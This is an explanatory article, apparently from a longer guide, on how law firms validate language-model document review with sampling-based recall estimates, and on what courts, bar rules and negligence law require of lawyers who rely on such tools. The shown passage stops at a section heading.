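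### Files the software cannot process

Review tools mark some failures themselves. Relativity advises users to retry documents after a communication error or a missing quotation, but not when the text is empty, too short or too long, because the same error will return. If the tool repeatedly fails to find a quotation in a document, a person should review the document. Image files can go to Relativity's separate image analysis. When another of its tools processes only part of a scan, Relativity tells users to check the missed pages by hand.

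Other files are excluded before the analysis starts. Relativity's privilege tool requires users to remove documents without extracted text before a project can run, so a scanned letter from a lawyer could miss the privilege check. According to *Large Text Indexing*, a help page from the software supplier Reveal, documents without indexed text get no analytics, including the vectors used for classification. Reveal lists scanned PDFs, corruption and encryption among the causes of missing indexed text.

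Partial text is harder to notice, because the model can still return a normal label. Reveal cuts some long messages to their first 10,000 characters and records this as an exception, which reviewers have to look up. An unfamiliar language may produce no warning. None of the error messages listed for Relativity's review tool concerns language. According to an older Relativity page, the company tested the tool mainly on English documents, although the underlying model had been evaluated in 83 languages.

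A firm can find files that dropped out by comparing the number of documents it collected with the number that received a label. If it collected 1,000,000 documents and the tool returned 985,000 labels and 9,000 errors, the other 6,000 never entered the analysis.

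## What does sampling by human reviewers catch that detectors miss?

A detector scores how unusual a document is, so it gives no warning when a model mislabels an ordinary email or keeps applying a request that a judge has since narrowed. Reviewers who read a random sample of the whole collection can find such errors because they compare each label with the document's contents.

To estimate recall, a lawyer labels the sampled documents without seeing the model's labels, then counts how many of the responsive ones the model also found. If the lawyer finds 70 and the model found 63 of them, estimated recall is 90%. The estimate includes the seven missed documents whatever caused the model to miss them. But every document must have the same chance of selection, including files without extracted text. The lawyer also has to read the original file, because converting a checklist to text can remove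 its ticks, and someone who reads only the converted text won't see them either.

The uncertainty in estimated recall depends on the number of responsive documents in the sample. With 70, an estimate of 90% is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.05², or about 138 responsive documents. If 7% of the documents are responsive, a sample of about 2,000 would contain that many. If only 0.6% are, the lawyer would have to read about 23,000.

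When a review combines several methods, *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) recommends validating it with one sample across the full collection. Testing each stage separately can mislead because losses compound. If search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and the software finds 70% of those, overall recall is only 35%.

### What an elusion sample leaves out

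An elusion sample is drawn only from the documents that a review set aside. Some sampling of those documents is unavoidable. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on the selected documents alone can't put any useful limit on the number of responsive documents missed, because those labels would be the same even if every document set aside were responsive.

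However, an elusion sample can miss errors in documents that reviewers have already read. A review with continuous active learning leaves three groups of documents: those that reviewers marked responsive, those they marked not responsive, and those nobody read. Lawyers often sample only the unread group and assume that the reviewers made no mistakes. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by the professional association ACEDS, gives a hypothetical example with 5,000,000 documents.

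| Group | Documents | Sample size | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, estimated recall is 250,000/(250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Nearly all the drop comes from the 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers read and rejected. Correcting only for the 25,000 nonresponsive documents they wrongly accepted would lower the estimate to 74%.

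Stratified sampling means sampling each group separately and weighting the results by group size. Judges in two large American cases have required it instead of an elusion sample alone. One possible cause of such a gap, according to ACEDS, is adding documents unlike the original ones without changing the reviewers' instructions. People can therefore mislabel unfamiliar documents too, and an elusion sample won't reveal those errors.

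*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gaps in a review of 169,000 documents from Irish litigation over the failure of an insurance company. Experienced barristers used a commercial active learning tool to review the documents for ten topics. The table covers the six topics for which the researchers also completed a stratified test.

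| Topic | Elusion sample, original reviewer | Same sample, independent reviewer | Stratified sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Audit work | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Dealings with a separate entity | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| Loans and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion samples gave recall 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified test on five topics, and lower recall on one. The paper's formula adds up responsive documents in the samples with no stated weights for group size, so the exact figures in the last column are somewhat uncertain.

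On loans and guarantees, a second reading of the same elusion sample (a random sample of the unread documents) cut estimated recall from 91% to 40%. Barristers had found only about 1,100 responsive documents on this topic and left about 164,000 documents unread. In an elusion sample of 2,395, which the paper describes as typical, each responsive document would represent about 69 responsive documents among those unread, so about 20 more in the sample would be enough to cause the drop.

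O'Halloran and colleagues argue that lawyers should stop using elusion tests because reviewers who know they are reading discarded documents expect to find nothing responsive, and often have an interest in finishing. Their stratified test avoids this by hiding earlier labels, but it required up to 5,600 documents per topic, partly because they were comparing two tools.

The name of a software test may not reveal that it makes the same assumption. According to Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the "Elusion with Recall" test samples the entire project, but it assumes that already labelled documents are labelled correctly and doesn't send them back to reviewers.

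Even when a language model labels every document, leaving none unread, relying on an elusion sample without checking the "responsive" labels can overestimate recall. In the opioid study, treating all 224 of the model's "responsive" labels as correct would give a recall of 224/(224 + 9), or 96%, instead of 88%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a lower limit on recall that uses samples from both groups:

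recall ≥ N₁L₁/(N₁L₁ + N₀U₀).

In the opioid sample, the model selected 22.4% of the documents and set aside the other 77.6%. The lower confidence limit on the share of selected documents that are responsive is about 22.8%, and the upper limit on that share among the discarded ones is about 2.2%. Recall is therefore at least 0.224 × 0.228/(0.224 × 0.228 + 0.776 × 0.022), or about 75%, with 95% confidence.

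A low elusion rate means little without the collection's richness. In a collection with a richness of 0.6%, a program that flagged no documents would have an elusion rate of 0.6%. Redgrave LLP reports elusion rates of 1% for the prompted tool and 3% for the older workflow.

### How 88% and 64% became comparable

The Redgrave study (June 2026) illustrates how much the choice of sample and reviewer matters. Robinson (2026) describes the set-up in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*. One lawyer revised the prompt for Relativity's aiR for Review 43 times over about 18 hours, then ran it on all 45,004 documents. Separately, 24 contract reviewers spent about 1,123 hours reading 34,409 of the documents in the order that Relativity's active learning software ranked them, and read the other 10,595 afterwards.

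A Redgrave lawyer who was also a co-author of the study then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results. Of the 73 documents the lawyer found responsive, aiR had found 64 and the contract reviewers 47. Recall was 87.7% for aiR (95% confidence interval 78% to 94%) and 64.4% for the contract reviewers (52% to 75%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

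The older workflow's elusion sample had put recall at 100%. That estimate was nearly right for the software, which had ranked about 71 of the 73 responsive documents above its cutoff. Reviewers had read and rejected most of the 26 missed documents. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that these rejections also went back into the software as training examples.

The headline figures are not directly comparable because people filtered only the older workflow's results. In their reanalysis (October 2026), Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both methods with and without that filtering.

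| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| Software | 88% | 97.2% |

When contract reviewers made the final decision, the difference was well within sampling error. No method could have exceeded 64% under that rule, because the reviewers had rejected the rest.

The 97.2% recall appears to come from accepting all 34,409 documents above the software's cutoff, which is 76% of the collection. Precision would then be about 9%, barely above the 7.3% from choosing documents at random. Cormack and Grossman concede that such a review would probably cost too much. Their better evidence is the classifier trained on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' labels, although it uses a method they developed.

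The right comparison depends on the decision. A firm that might replace contract reviewers with a prompted model needs to compare the two complete processes, as Redgrave LLP did. The reanalysis is more useful to a firm that will have people check the results anyway and wants to know which software to use before that check. For that firm, the work would take more than the 18 hours, because reviewers would also have to read the roughly 10,000 documents that aiR selected. At the contract reviewers' speed, that would take about 330 hours.

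### What "marginal" and "error" do to recall

The 87.7% also depends on which labels count as finding a document. Cormack and Grossman found that the figure required counting documents that aiR labelled "marginal" or "error", as well as those labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive". They compared both versions with the expert's labels using overlap, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
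|---|---|
| Contract reviewers | 0.32 |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 of their labels | 0.36 |
| aiR, "responsive" and "highly responsive" only | 0.42 |
| aiR, with "marginal" and "error" added | 0.28 |

With the narrower set of labels, aiR agreed with the expert better than the contract reviewers did, but with the wider set it agreed less well because it selected many more documents that the expert rejected. According to Cormack and Grossman, these are the only two usable cutoffs, and the tool offers no principled way to choose between them.

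Counting a document as found when the tool returns an error makes sense if a person will read it, but this can inflate recall when many files are unfamiliar to the tool. If the tool returned an error for every one of 20,000 chat exports, its recall on them would be 100% even though it had classified none. A firm can avoid this by reporting errors separately.

### Whose labels are correct?

Sampling measures how often a system agrees with the person who reads the sample. After the blind review, the expert in the Redgrave study reread 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had selected, this time with access to aiR's reasons. He changed ten to responsive and, as Cameron notes, moved six more to borderline. If all ten changes were right, his first reading had found only 73 of at least 83 responsive documents, or at most 88%.

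But a fluent explanation may have persuaded him without correcting a real mistake, and no second expert checked. He also didn't reconsider the documents he had called responsive. Adding the ten documents would raise aiR's recall slightly, to 74/83, or 89%. The older workflow's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the contract reviewers had accepted, so the gap between the two complete processes would remain.

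A few mistaken labels can change estimated recall when responsive documents are rare. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 70 responsive documents and the model found 63. If the lawyer wrongly marks 1% of the other 930 as responsive, and the model rejected all of those, estimated recall falls from 90% to 63/79, or 80%. The limits that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate assume correct labels, so they don't include this uncertainty. Having a second lawyer label part of the sample independently would show how large the uncertainty might be.

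The opioid litigation attracted so much press coverage and commentary that Cormack and Grossman warn the results may not hold for new matters without such publicity. A language model's training data may have included material about the companies and their sales practices, while a private dispute could depend on products and nicknames that were not in that data.

Keeling and colleagues measured high recall in a closed matter, which is some evidence that the tool can work on a case that isn't famous. But the matters also differed in other ways. The 45,004 opioid documents were a non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, so the recall measured on them may not apply even to the rest of that collection.

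### How a good average hides a bad group

Even a perfectly labelled random sample can hide a failure on a small group. Suppose that 7% of the 980,000 ordinary documents in the collection and 5% of the 20,000 chat exports are responsive, and that the model finds 90% of the responsive ordinary documents but only 20% of the responsive chats.

| Group | Responsive | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
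| Ordinary documents | 68,600 | 61,740 | 6,860 | 90% |
| Chat exports | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Whole collection | 69,600 | 61,940 | 7,660 | 89.0% |

The chats lower overall recall by only one point, although they account for more than a tenth of the missed documents. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about 20 chats, one of them responsive. The whole sample would contain about 70 responsive documents, so the uncertainty in recall would be about 7 points, which is too large to detect the effect of the chats.

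There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no responsive chat. If it contains one that the model missed, that chat will be among about eight missed documents, and a lawyer could easily take it for an isolated mistake. Looking up the file type of each missed document takes almost no effort, but one chat is too little evidence to estimate recall on chats.

### Sampling each group separately

A firm that knows about the chats can sample them separately. The table gives the expected results if the model's recall on chats is 20%.

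| Chats read | Responsive | Found by the model | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 400 | 20 | 4 | 6% to 44% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |

Reading 200 chats is enough to rule out a recall of 90%. A random sample of the whole collection would need about 10,000 documents to include 200 chats. Showing that the model works well takes more reading. If it found 18 of 20 responsive chats, its recall could still be as low as 68%, and if it found 45 of 50, its recall could be as low as 78%.

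The firm has to weight the results when it combines groups. Suppose it reads 1,000 ordinary documents, of which 70 are responsive and the model found 63, and 1,000 chats, of which 50 are responsive and the model found 10. Adding the counts gives a recall of 73/120, or 61%. That is far too low, because chats make up half of the sample but only 2% of the collection. Each sampled ordinary document represents 980 documents and each sampled chat represents 20, so the correct estimate is

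(980 × 63 + 20 × 10)/(980 × 70 + 20 × 50) = 89.0%.

The firm should still report the 20% for chats separately, because the weighted average hides it again.

If nobody has noticed the chats, the firm can group documents by detector score instead. The better detector in the earlier example flagged 68,000 documents, including 19,000 chats. A random sample of 1,000 flagged documents would contain about 280 chats. The lawyer would find about 64 responsive documents in the sample, including 16 that the model missed. About 11 of those 16 would be chats. The model's recall would be about 75% among flagged documents and 90% among the rest. Batch tests can also suggest which deliveries to sample separately.

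Neither method helps much with a handful of unusual documents scattered through the collection. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one document from a group that makes up a fraction f of the collection, the firm must read about 3/f documents. That means reading 3,000 documents for a group that makes up 0.1% of the collection, and more than 70,000 for 40 insurance policies in a million documents.

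The same arithmetic applies when a firm wants to show that few responsive documents remain in a discarded group. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that if a sample of n contains none, the responsive share is below ε with confidence 1 − δ when

n ≥ log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − ε)).

To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of the unselected documents are responsive, reviewers need a random sample of 598 that contains no responsive documents. Suppose a new prompt selects 1,000 of 20,000 chats, and reviewers confirm that 950 of those are responsive. If a sample of 598 from the other 19,000 contains no responsive chats, then with 95% confidence the prompt missed at most 95, so recall on chats is at least 950/1,045, or 91%. If reviewers had confirmed only 95, the same sample result would show only that recall is at least 50%.

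A sample with no responsive chats is also hard to get. If 50 responsive chats remain among the 19,000, true recall is 95%, but the chance that the sample includes none of them is only about one in five. A firm would usually do better to plan a larger sample that allows for a few misses.

### When must a firm repeat a validation?

A sample is a fair test of a prompt, model and cutoff only if the firm chose them without using the sample's labels. If lawyers study the missed chats, rewrite the prompt to catch them and score it on the same sample, the result will probably be too good. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that even knowing whether the first version passed spoils the sample for testing a revision made in response. The lawyers can keep using the old sample to improve the prompt, but they need a fresh one to test it. The Redgrave study was a fair test in this respect, because the lawyer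 had finished the prompt before the expert labelled the sample.

Other changes require less reading.

| Change | What the firm can keep | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier replaces the model | The lawyer's labels | Run the new model on the same sample and recount |
| New software converts the files | The lawyer's labels on the originals | Convert the sampled files again and rerun the model |
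| A new source of documents arrives | The estimate for the old documents | Sample the new source and combine the results by size |
| A judge narrows the request | Labels of "not responsive" | Reread the responsive documents and rerun the model with the new request |
| A judge widens the request | Labels of "responsive" | Reread the documents labelled "not responsive" and rerun the model |

Reusing the labels works only if nobody has used them to adjust the model or prompt. After a request narrows, the lawyer might need to reread only 70 documents instead of 1,000. But fewer of them will remain responsive, so the recall estimate becomes less certain and the firm may need a larger sample.

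Testing revised prompts until one passes makes it more likely that a firm will accept an inadequate one. If an inadequate prompt has a 5% chance of passing, five inadequate prompts tested on fresh samples have a 23% chance of producing at least one pass. A firm that plans in advance for up to ten versions can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing each a risk of 0.5%. With an elusion limit of 0.5%, each version then needs a clean sample of 1,058 documents instead of 598.

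## What do courts and bar rules require of lawyers?

American lawyers who use a model to review documents have general duties of competence, supervision and reasonable inquiry, most of them older than language models. The rules rarely mention testing a tool on documents like the ones under review. But they require lawyers to act reasonably, and a test on emails gives a lawyer little reason to rely on the model's labels for chats.

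### Competence and supervision

Each state has its own rules of professional conduct, usually based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. A comment to the rule adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that its lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends similar duties to work by non-lawyers, including outside companies that run document databases. A firm can therefore hire a supplier to run the model, but its lawyers still have to judge whether the results are good enough.

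The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these rules to generative AI. It is advisory, because state authorities discipline lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers need to maintain a reasonable, current understanding of what the specific tool they use can and cannot do. How much of the output they have to check depends on the tool and the task. Managers should set clear policies on AI use and train their staff. According to the opinion, limited or outdated training data can also make a tool unreliable. For document review, though, the range of documents in the firm's own test matters more than the range in the training data.

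The opinion gives an example of such a test, in which a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has read a smaller subset of the contracts, compared them with their summaries and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the rest. The example does not specify how to choose the subset.

The choice of which documents to test can determine whether the test is useful. Suppose a data room holds 2,000 contracts, 300 of them from a Swiss subsidiary, and the lawyer tests the first 50, which all come from the New York office. The lawyer has tested a subset but learned almost nothing about the Swiss contracts. A random sample of 50 would probably include seven or eight of them, enough to alert the lawyer that they exist.

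The opinion also lets lawyers do less checking of a tool made for legal work if their experience with it gives them good reason to rely on it. That experience may come from another client, whose files had different formats and vocabulary.

Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, considers the bar guidance generally sound but objects that it assumes staff and resources most law practices lack. A lawyer working alone may have no committee to choose suppliers and no security team to examine their contracts. Reading a random sample requires neither and is one of the less demanding precautions.

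The ABA's Model Rules may become more specific. A New York City Bar Association committee wants them to include a national framework for AI, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

### New York and California

On 31 October 2026, New York's state bar association approved 20 guidelines on lawyers' use of AI. The guidelines show how bar leaders expect lawyers to apply existing duties, but they do not amend the state's rules of professional conduct (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026). *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that the association's aims include ensuring that people make legal decisions and reducing bias.

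In the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guideline 1A covers competent use of AI tools, 1B covers bias, reliability and "consequential uses", and 3A covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work. Guideline 9D covers lawyers' duty to supervise non-lawyers, vendors and automated systems. None of the 20 guideline titles mentions testing or validation. Checking a review tool on a new type of document would fit best under reliability (1B) and verification (3A).

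New York's courts have their own rule on AI, Part 161. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes the rule as largely reflecting existing ethical duties.

California has gone further by putting duties into a statute. Senate Bill 574 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers lawyers who use generative AI in their practice. Arnold & Porter's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) describes its main requirements:

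- Lawyers may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI.
- They may not enter confidential information into a system unless only they and authorised people with duties of confidentiality can access it.
- They have to take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output and correct errors in it.
- They have to disclose the use of generative AI to the court for documents they submit.
- A lawyer responsible for a filing has to verify every citation in it personally.

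The duty to verify output is the most relevant to unfamiliar documents. Arnold & Porter note that this duty appears to cover AI output in general, not only court filings. A "not responsive" label on a chat message would then be output that a lawyer must take reasonable steps to verify. Rereading every document would defeat the purpose of using the model, so the obvious step is to check a sample. The duty to correct errors may go beyond the sample. If reviewers read 200 chats and find that the model missed eight of the ten responsive ones, correcting those eight labels would leave many similar errors among the other 19,800 chats.

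Personally checking citations does much less to address the problem, because it can catch an invented email or a misleading description of a real one, but not an email the model failed to find.

The ban on delegation could cause disputes about tools that make the final decision on each document. Lawyers who write the review protocol, test the results and decide when to stop have a good argument that they have kept the legal judgment. That argument is weaker for a group of documents that nobody has tested. The statute also does not specify how much AI involvement triggers the disclosure duty, so a court may have to decide whether the duty applies to a motion that a lawyer wrote unaided but based on emails that a model selected.

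In the State Bar of California's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026), its ethics committee asked to publish a new version of the guidance and reported on plans to add AI to the professional rules.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

In federal lawsuits, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a document request. By signing, the lawyer certifies, among other things, that the response is consistent with the rules, to the best of their knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry". If the lawyer breaches this duty without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

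The rule does not mention software or error rates. The 1983 committee notes describe an objective standard that depends on all the circumstances. A lawyer may rely on what the client and other lawyers say when appropriate. The signature certifies only that the lawyer has made a reasonable effort to see that the client provides every responsive document, not that the lawyer has found them all.

A lawyer who knows that the 20,000 chat exports arrived after the test, and signs without anyone checking a sample of them, would struggle to defend the inquiry as reasonable. Ignoring a folder in which a detector flagged most of the files would also be hard to defend. Missing 40 insurance policies scattered among a million documents is easier to defend, because even a large random sample would probably contain none of them.

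Under Rule 26(e), a party that learns after producing documents that its response was materially incomplete has to correct it in a timely manner, unless the other side already has the information. If a firm discovers in March that the model missed hundreds of relevant chats in January, it generally has to supplement the January response.

### From *Da Silva Moore* to stratified samples

American judges have applied these rules to review software since 2012. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first judicial opinion approving the use of trained classification software. The agreed method included several rounds of training and a final random sample of about 2,400 discarded documents, in effect an elusion sample.

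The plaintiffs argued that no lawyer could certify such a production as complete under Rule 26(g). Peck answered that the rule did not require lawyers to certify that a document production was complete, and that no search method could guarantee completeness with so many emails. He also refused to approve in advance the defendant's plan to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, because the right stopping point depended on the results.

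Later judges have usually let the party producing the documents choose its search method, and disputes have shifted to how to test that method. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Judge Peck declined to make the city use technology-assisted review (TAR), although he thought it would work better than keywords.

In the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation (2018), Maura Grossman, a court-appointed special master, wrote a validation protocol that later courts have copied. It requires a sample of 500 documents that reviewers marked responsive, 500 that they marked not responsive and 2,000 that the software excluded from review. An expert labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

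The protocol treats recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The final judgment also depends on how many documents the review missed and what kind they were. This second consideration is the closest any of these authorities comes to requiring attention to unfamiliar documents. For example, a review could exceed the suggested range with 89% overall recall but find only 20% of the responsive chats, and the other side could still object that it had missed most of one kind of evidence.

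Judges imposed the same approach in two multidistrict litigations (MDLs), which are large sets of lawsuits grouped before a single court. In May 2024, the court handling sexual assault claims against Uber (MDL 3084, in northern California) rejected the company's plan to use only an elusion sample and ordered samples of the sizes used in *Broiler Chicken*. In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Singh issued a similar order in litigation over insulin prices (MDL 3080, in New Jersey). An ACEDS footnote mistakenly gives the New Jersey case number for the Uber order.

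Singh was reluctant to force a producing party to use its opponent's validation method, but the defendant still had to show that its own method was reasonable. It had not done so on the limited record before the court. The judge was concerned that the defendant's method would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

The authorities behind this line are not all independent of one another. Grossman wrote the 2018 protocol and co-wrote the Irish study that criticised elusion tests. Douglas Forrest wrote the ACEDS article and advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both the Uber and insulin cases. The arithmetic supports their criticism of elusion samples, but the orders don't show that most judges would require the same sample sizes.

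### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

On 1 July 2026, a court issued what *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes as the first federal ruling to accept a generative tool for final decisions on responsiveness. LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs that it would run 25 search strings and give only the matching documents to Relativity's aiR for Review, the tool tested in the opioid study. LinkedIn had used no training set, and people would check samples from each responsiveness category.

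The plaintiffs did not object to the AI tool, aiR. They asked the court to forbid the search strings, make LinkedIn run aiR on all its custodians' files, and order LinkedIn to provide more information about testing, including elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. The court refused all three requests. Because nobody had challenged aiR's role in making the final decisions, the case is limited authority for the view that a lawyer may always leave those decisions to a model.

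The court emphasised cost when discussing the search strings. Two custodians alone had more than 800 gigabytes of data, and all 19 had several terabytes. The plaintiffs had not shown that the strings were deficient, but the court ordered the parties to discuss them within 21 days.

A search for "discount" could exclude the finance department's emails about "margin support" before the model processes them. Samples of the documents the model classified as responsive or non-responsive would then not include those emails. A firm can find such omissions only by also sampling the documents that matched none of the search terms.

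The request for more metrics failed for a different reason. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched its files. The plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency, and the only one they identified was that the target population contained 204,444 documents. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose its intention to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done so.

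This may appear to conflict with the insulin decision, but the two courts were answering different questions.

| | *Insulin Pricing* (2025) | *Schulte* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute about testing | Which validation method the defendant should use | Whether the plaintiffs could get more test results |
| Who had to persuade the judge | The defendant, that its method was reasonable | The plaintiffs, that there was a specific deficiency |
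| Outcome | Samples from the whole collection | No order for more metrics |

Together, the decisions suggest that a party should be ready to defend a sound test, but may not have to show the results to an opponent who cannot point to a problem. *Schulte* did not approve validation by an elusion sample alone, since LinkedIn had said that people would check every category, not just the discarded documents. Neither ruling binds other courts.

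Under the rule in *Schulte*, the requesting party cannot get the metrics that might be the best evidence of a deficiency, but it has other ways to find one. ACEDS suggests looking for gaps in dates, custodians who produced far fewer documents than similar colleagues, and reports that are mentioned in other documents but missing from the production. If several people wrote "I'll message you the price" in emails, and the production includes no chat messages from them, the requesting party can make a much more specific complaint than one about the size of the collection.

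A party can also ask for metrics earlier, when the two sides negotiate the order that governs electronic documents. The order could require a separate recall estimate for each source that makes up more than a stated share of the collection, and a new test when either side adds a source.

Peck considers *Schulte* an extension of the principles in *Da Silva Moore*, and the court called aiR a form of TAR. The comparison is reasonable for legal purposes because both kinds of software can misjudge a document, and reviewers can check a sample of either one's results. However, a prompted tool comes with no training documents for the two sides to argue over, so its test sample is the only comparable record.

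### Proposed Evidence Rule 707

A stalled proposal in American evidence law addresses the range of inputs a tool was tested on more directly than any of the duties above. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was concerned that a party could avoid this requirement by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standards if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them.

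A draft note listed questions for judges. One, quoted in RumbergerKirk's *New AI Rule, Old Standard*, is whether the training data is representative enough to give accurate output "for the population involved in the case at hand". Another is whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to those of the case, which is close to asking whether the new inputs fall within the characterised input distribution.

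In November 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tentatively added that a process nobody can explain should usually fail the test. A party could still pass by showing how the machine was trained and proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. That would help with large language models, because a firm can measure their error rates even though their individual decisions are hard to explain.

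The proposal concerns evidence at trial, not the search for documents before it. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck had already held that Rule 702 does not apply to how a party searches for documents in discovery. Proskauer suggests that Rule 707 would extend to AI-assisted discovery tools, but it would apply only if a party offered the tools' output as evidence. An email found by software is still an ordinary email, but if a paralegal testified that a model had counted 3,200 complaints about late deliveries in a company's files, the count would be machine-generated evidence. The judge could then ask whether anyone had tested the model on the company's chats as well as its emails.

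The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the proposal could make routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage harder to admit. Other critics worried about the cost of experts for parties with little money. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. Proskauer reports that in June 2026 the committee that oversees changes to the federal court rules sent the proposal back for further study.

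The proposal's prospects have since worsened. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. Bellin points out that experts must already show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. A consultant whose expert testimony relies on a model's document labels could therefore face questions about the test sample even without a new rule.

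### England and Wales

English rules require more explanation before the search begins. Practice Direction 57AD requires parties in the business courts to search responsibly and conscientiously. For most larger disclosure exercises, the parties complete a joint Disclosure Review Document covering their data sources, custodians and proposed use of software. If more than 50,000 documents need review, a party that does not plan to use technology-assisted review (TAR) should explain why in the form. An opponent who sees chats listed among the data sources can ask at that stage whether the test of the software will include them.

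A party also has to disclose adverse documents that it already knows about, whether or not a search finds them. If a sales director remembers a damaging chat message, a model's "not responsive" label does not excuse the company from disclosing it. The company has to take reasonable steps to ask the people responsible for the events in dispute, including some former employees, whether they know of such documents. Their answers could also reveal nicknames and chat groups that the lawyers had not known to include in their test.

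English judges accepted predictive coding four years after *Da Silva Moore*. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), Master Matthews approved its use on about three million documents, partly because a full manual review would have cost far more. The parties had agreed to the method, so he did not have to choose between competing validation tests.

In *Ayinde* (2025), the leading English decision on lawyers' use of AI, the High Court considered two cases involving false citations. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 citations were to invented cases, and the solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because published guidance alone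 had not been enough.

A document review is harder to check than a citation. A lawyer can look up a cited case, but no authoritative source lists the responsive documents in a client's files. The nearest equivalent is for a lawyer to read a sample, which must include the new kinds of documents to provide any check on them. *Ayinde* does not discuss such sampling, but its treatment of the solicitor who failed to check the client's research suggests that a firm could not excuse itself by pointing to a supplier's accuracy figures.

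The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has been considering whether lawyers need new rules for using AI to prepare court documents. Its 2026 interim report proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated or altered the evidence in trial witness statements. For written arguments, the Council was prepared to rely on the responsibility of the lawyer whose name appears on them. The project mainly concerns documents that lawyers write, so the rules on disclosure still matter more for a model that reads a client's files.

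## When is failing to notice negligent, in law and in consulting?

Lawyers who break a court or bar rule risk sanctions or discipline. Under negligence law, a client who has lost money may also be able to recover it from the adviser. In England, the client has to prove that the adviser owed them a duty of care, breached it by doing worse than a reasonably competent member of the profession, and so caused a foreseeable loss. A lawyer plainly owes a duty to a paying client, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

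A missed document doesn't prove a breach, since careful reviewers miss some too.

Suppose a customer sues a British manufacturer for £3 million over a late delivery. The manufacturer's law firm must search 200,000 documents for anything relevant to the defence. It tests a prompt on 1,000 English emails, measures a recall of 90%, and then runs it on all the documents, including 20,000 Polish chat messages from the manufacturer's factory. In one of these, the customer's purchasing manager agrees to take delivery in May instead of March. The model labels the message irrelevant. The manufacturer, believing it has no defence, settles for £2 million. A factory employee later finds the message, and the manufacturer sues its lawyers.

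### How far does common practice settle the standard?

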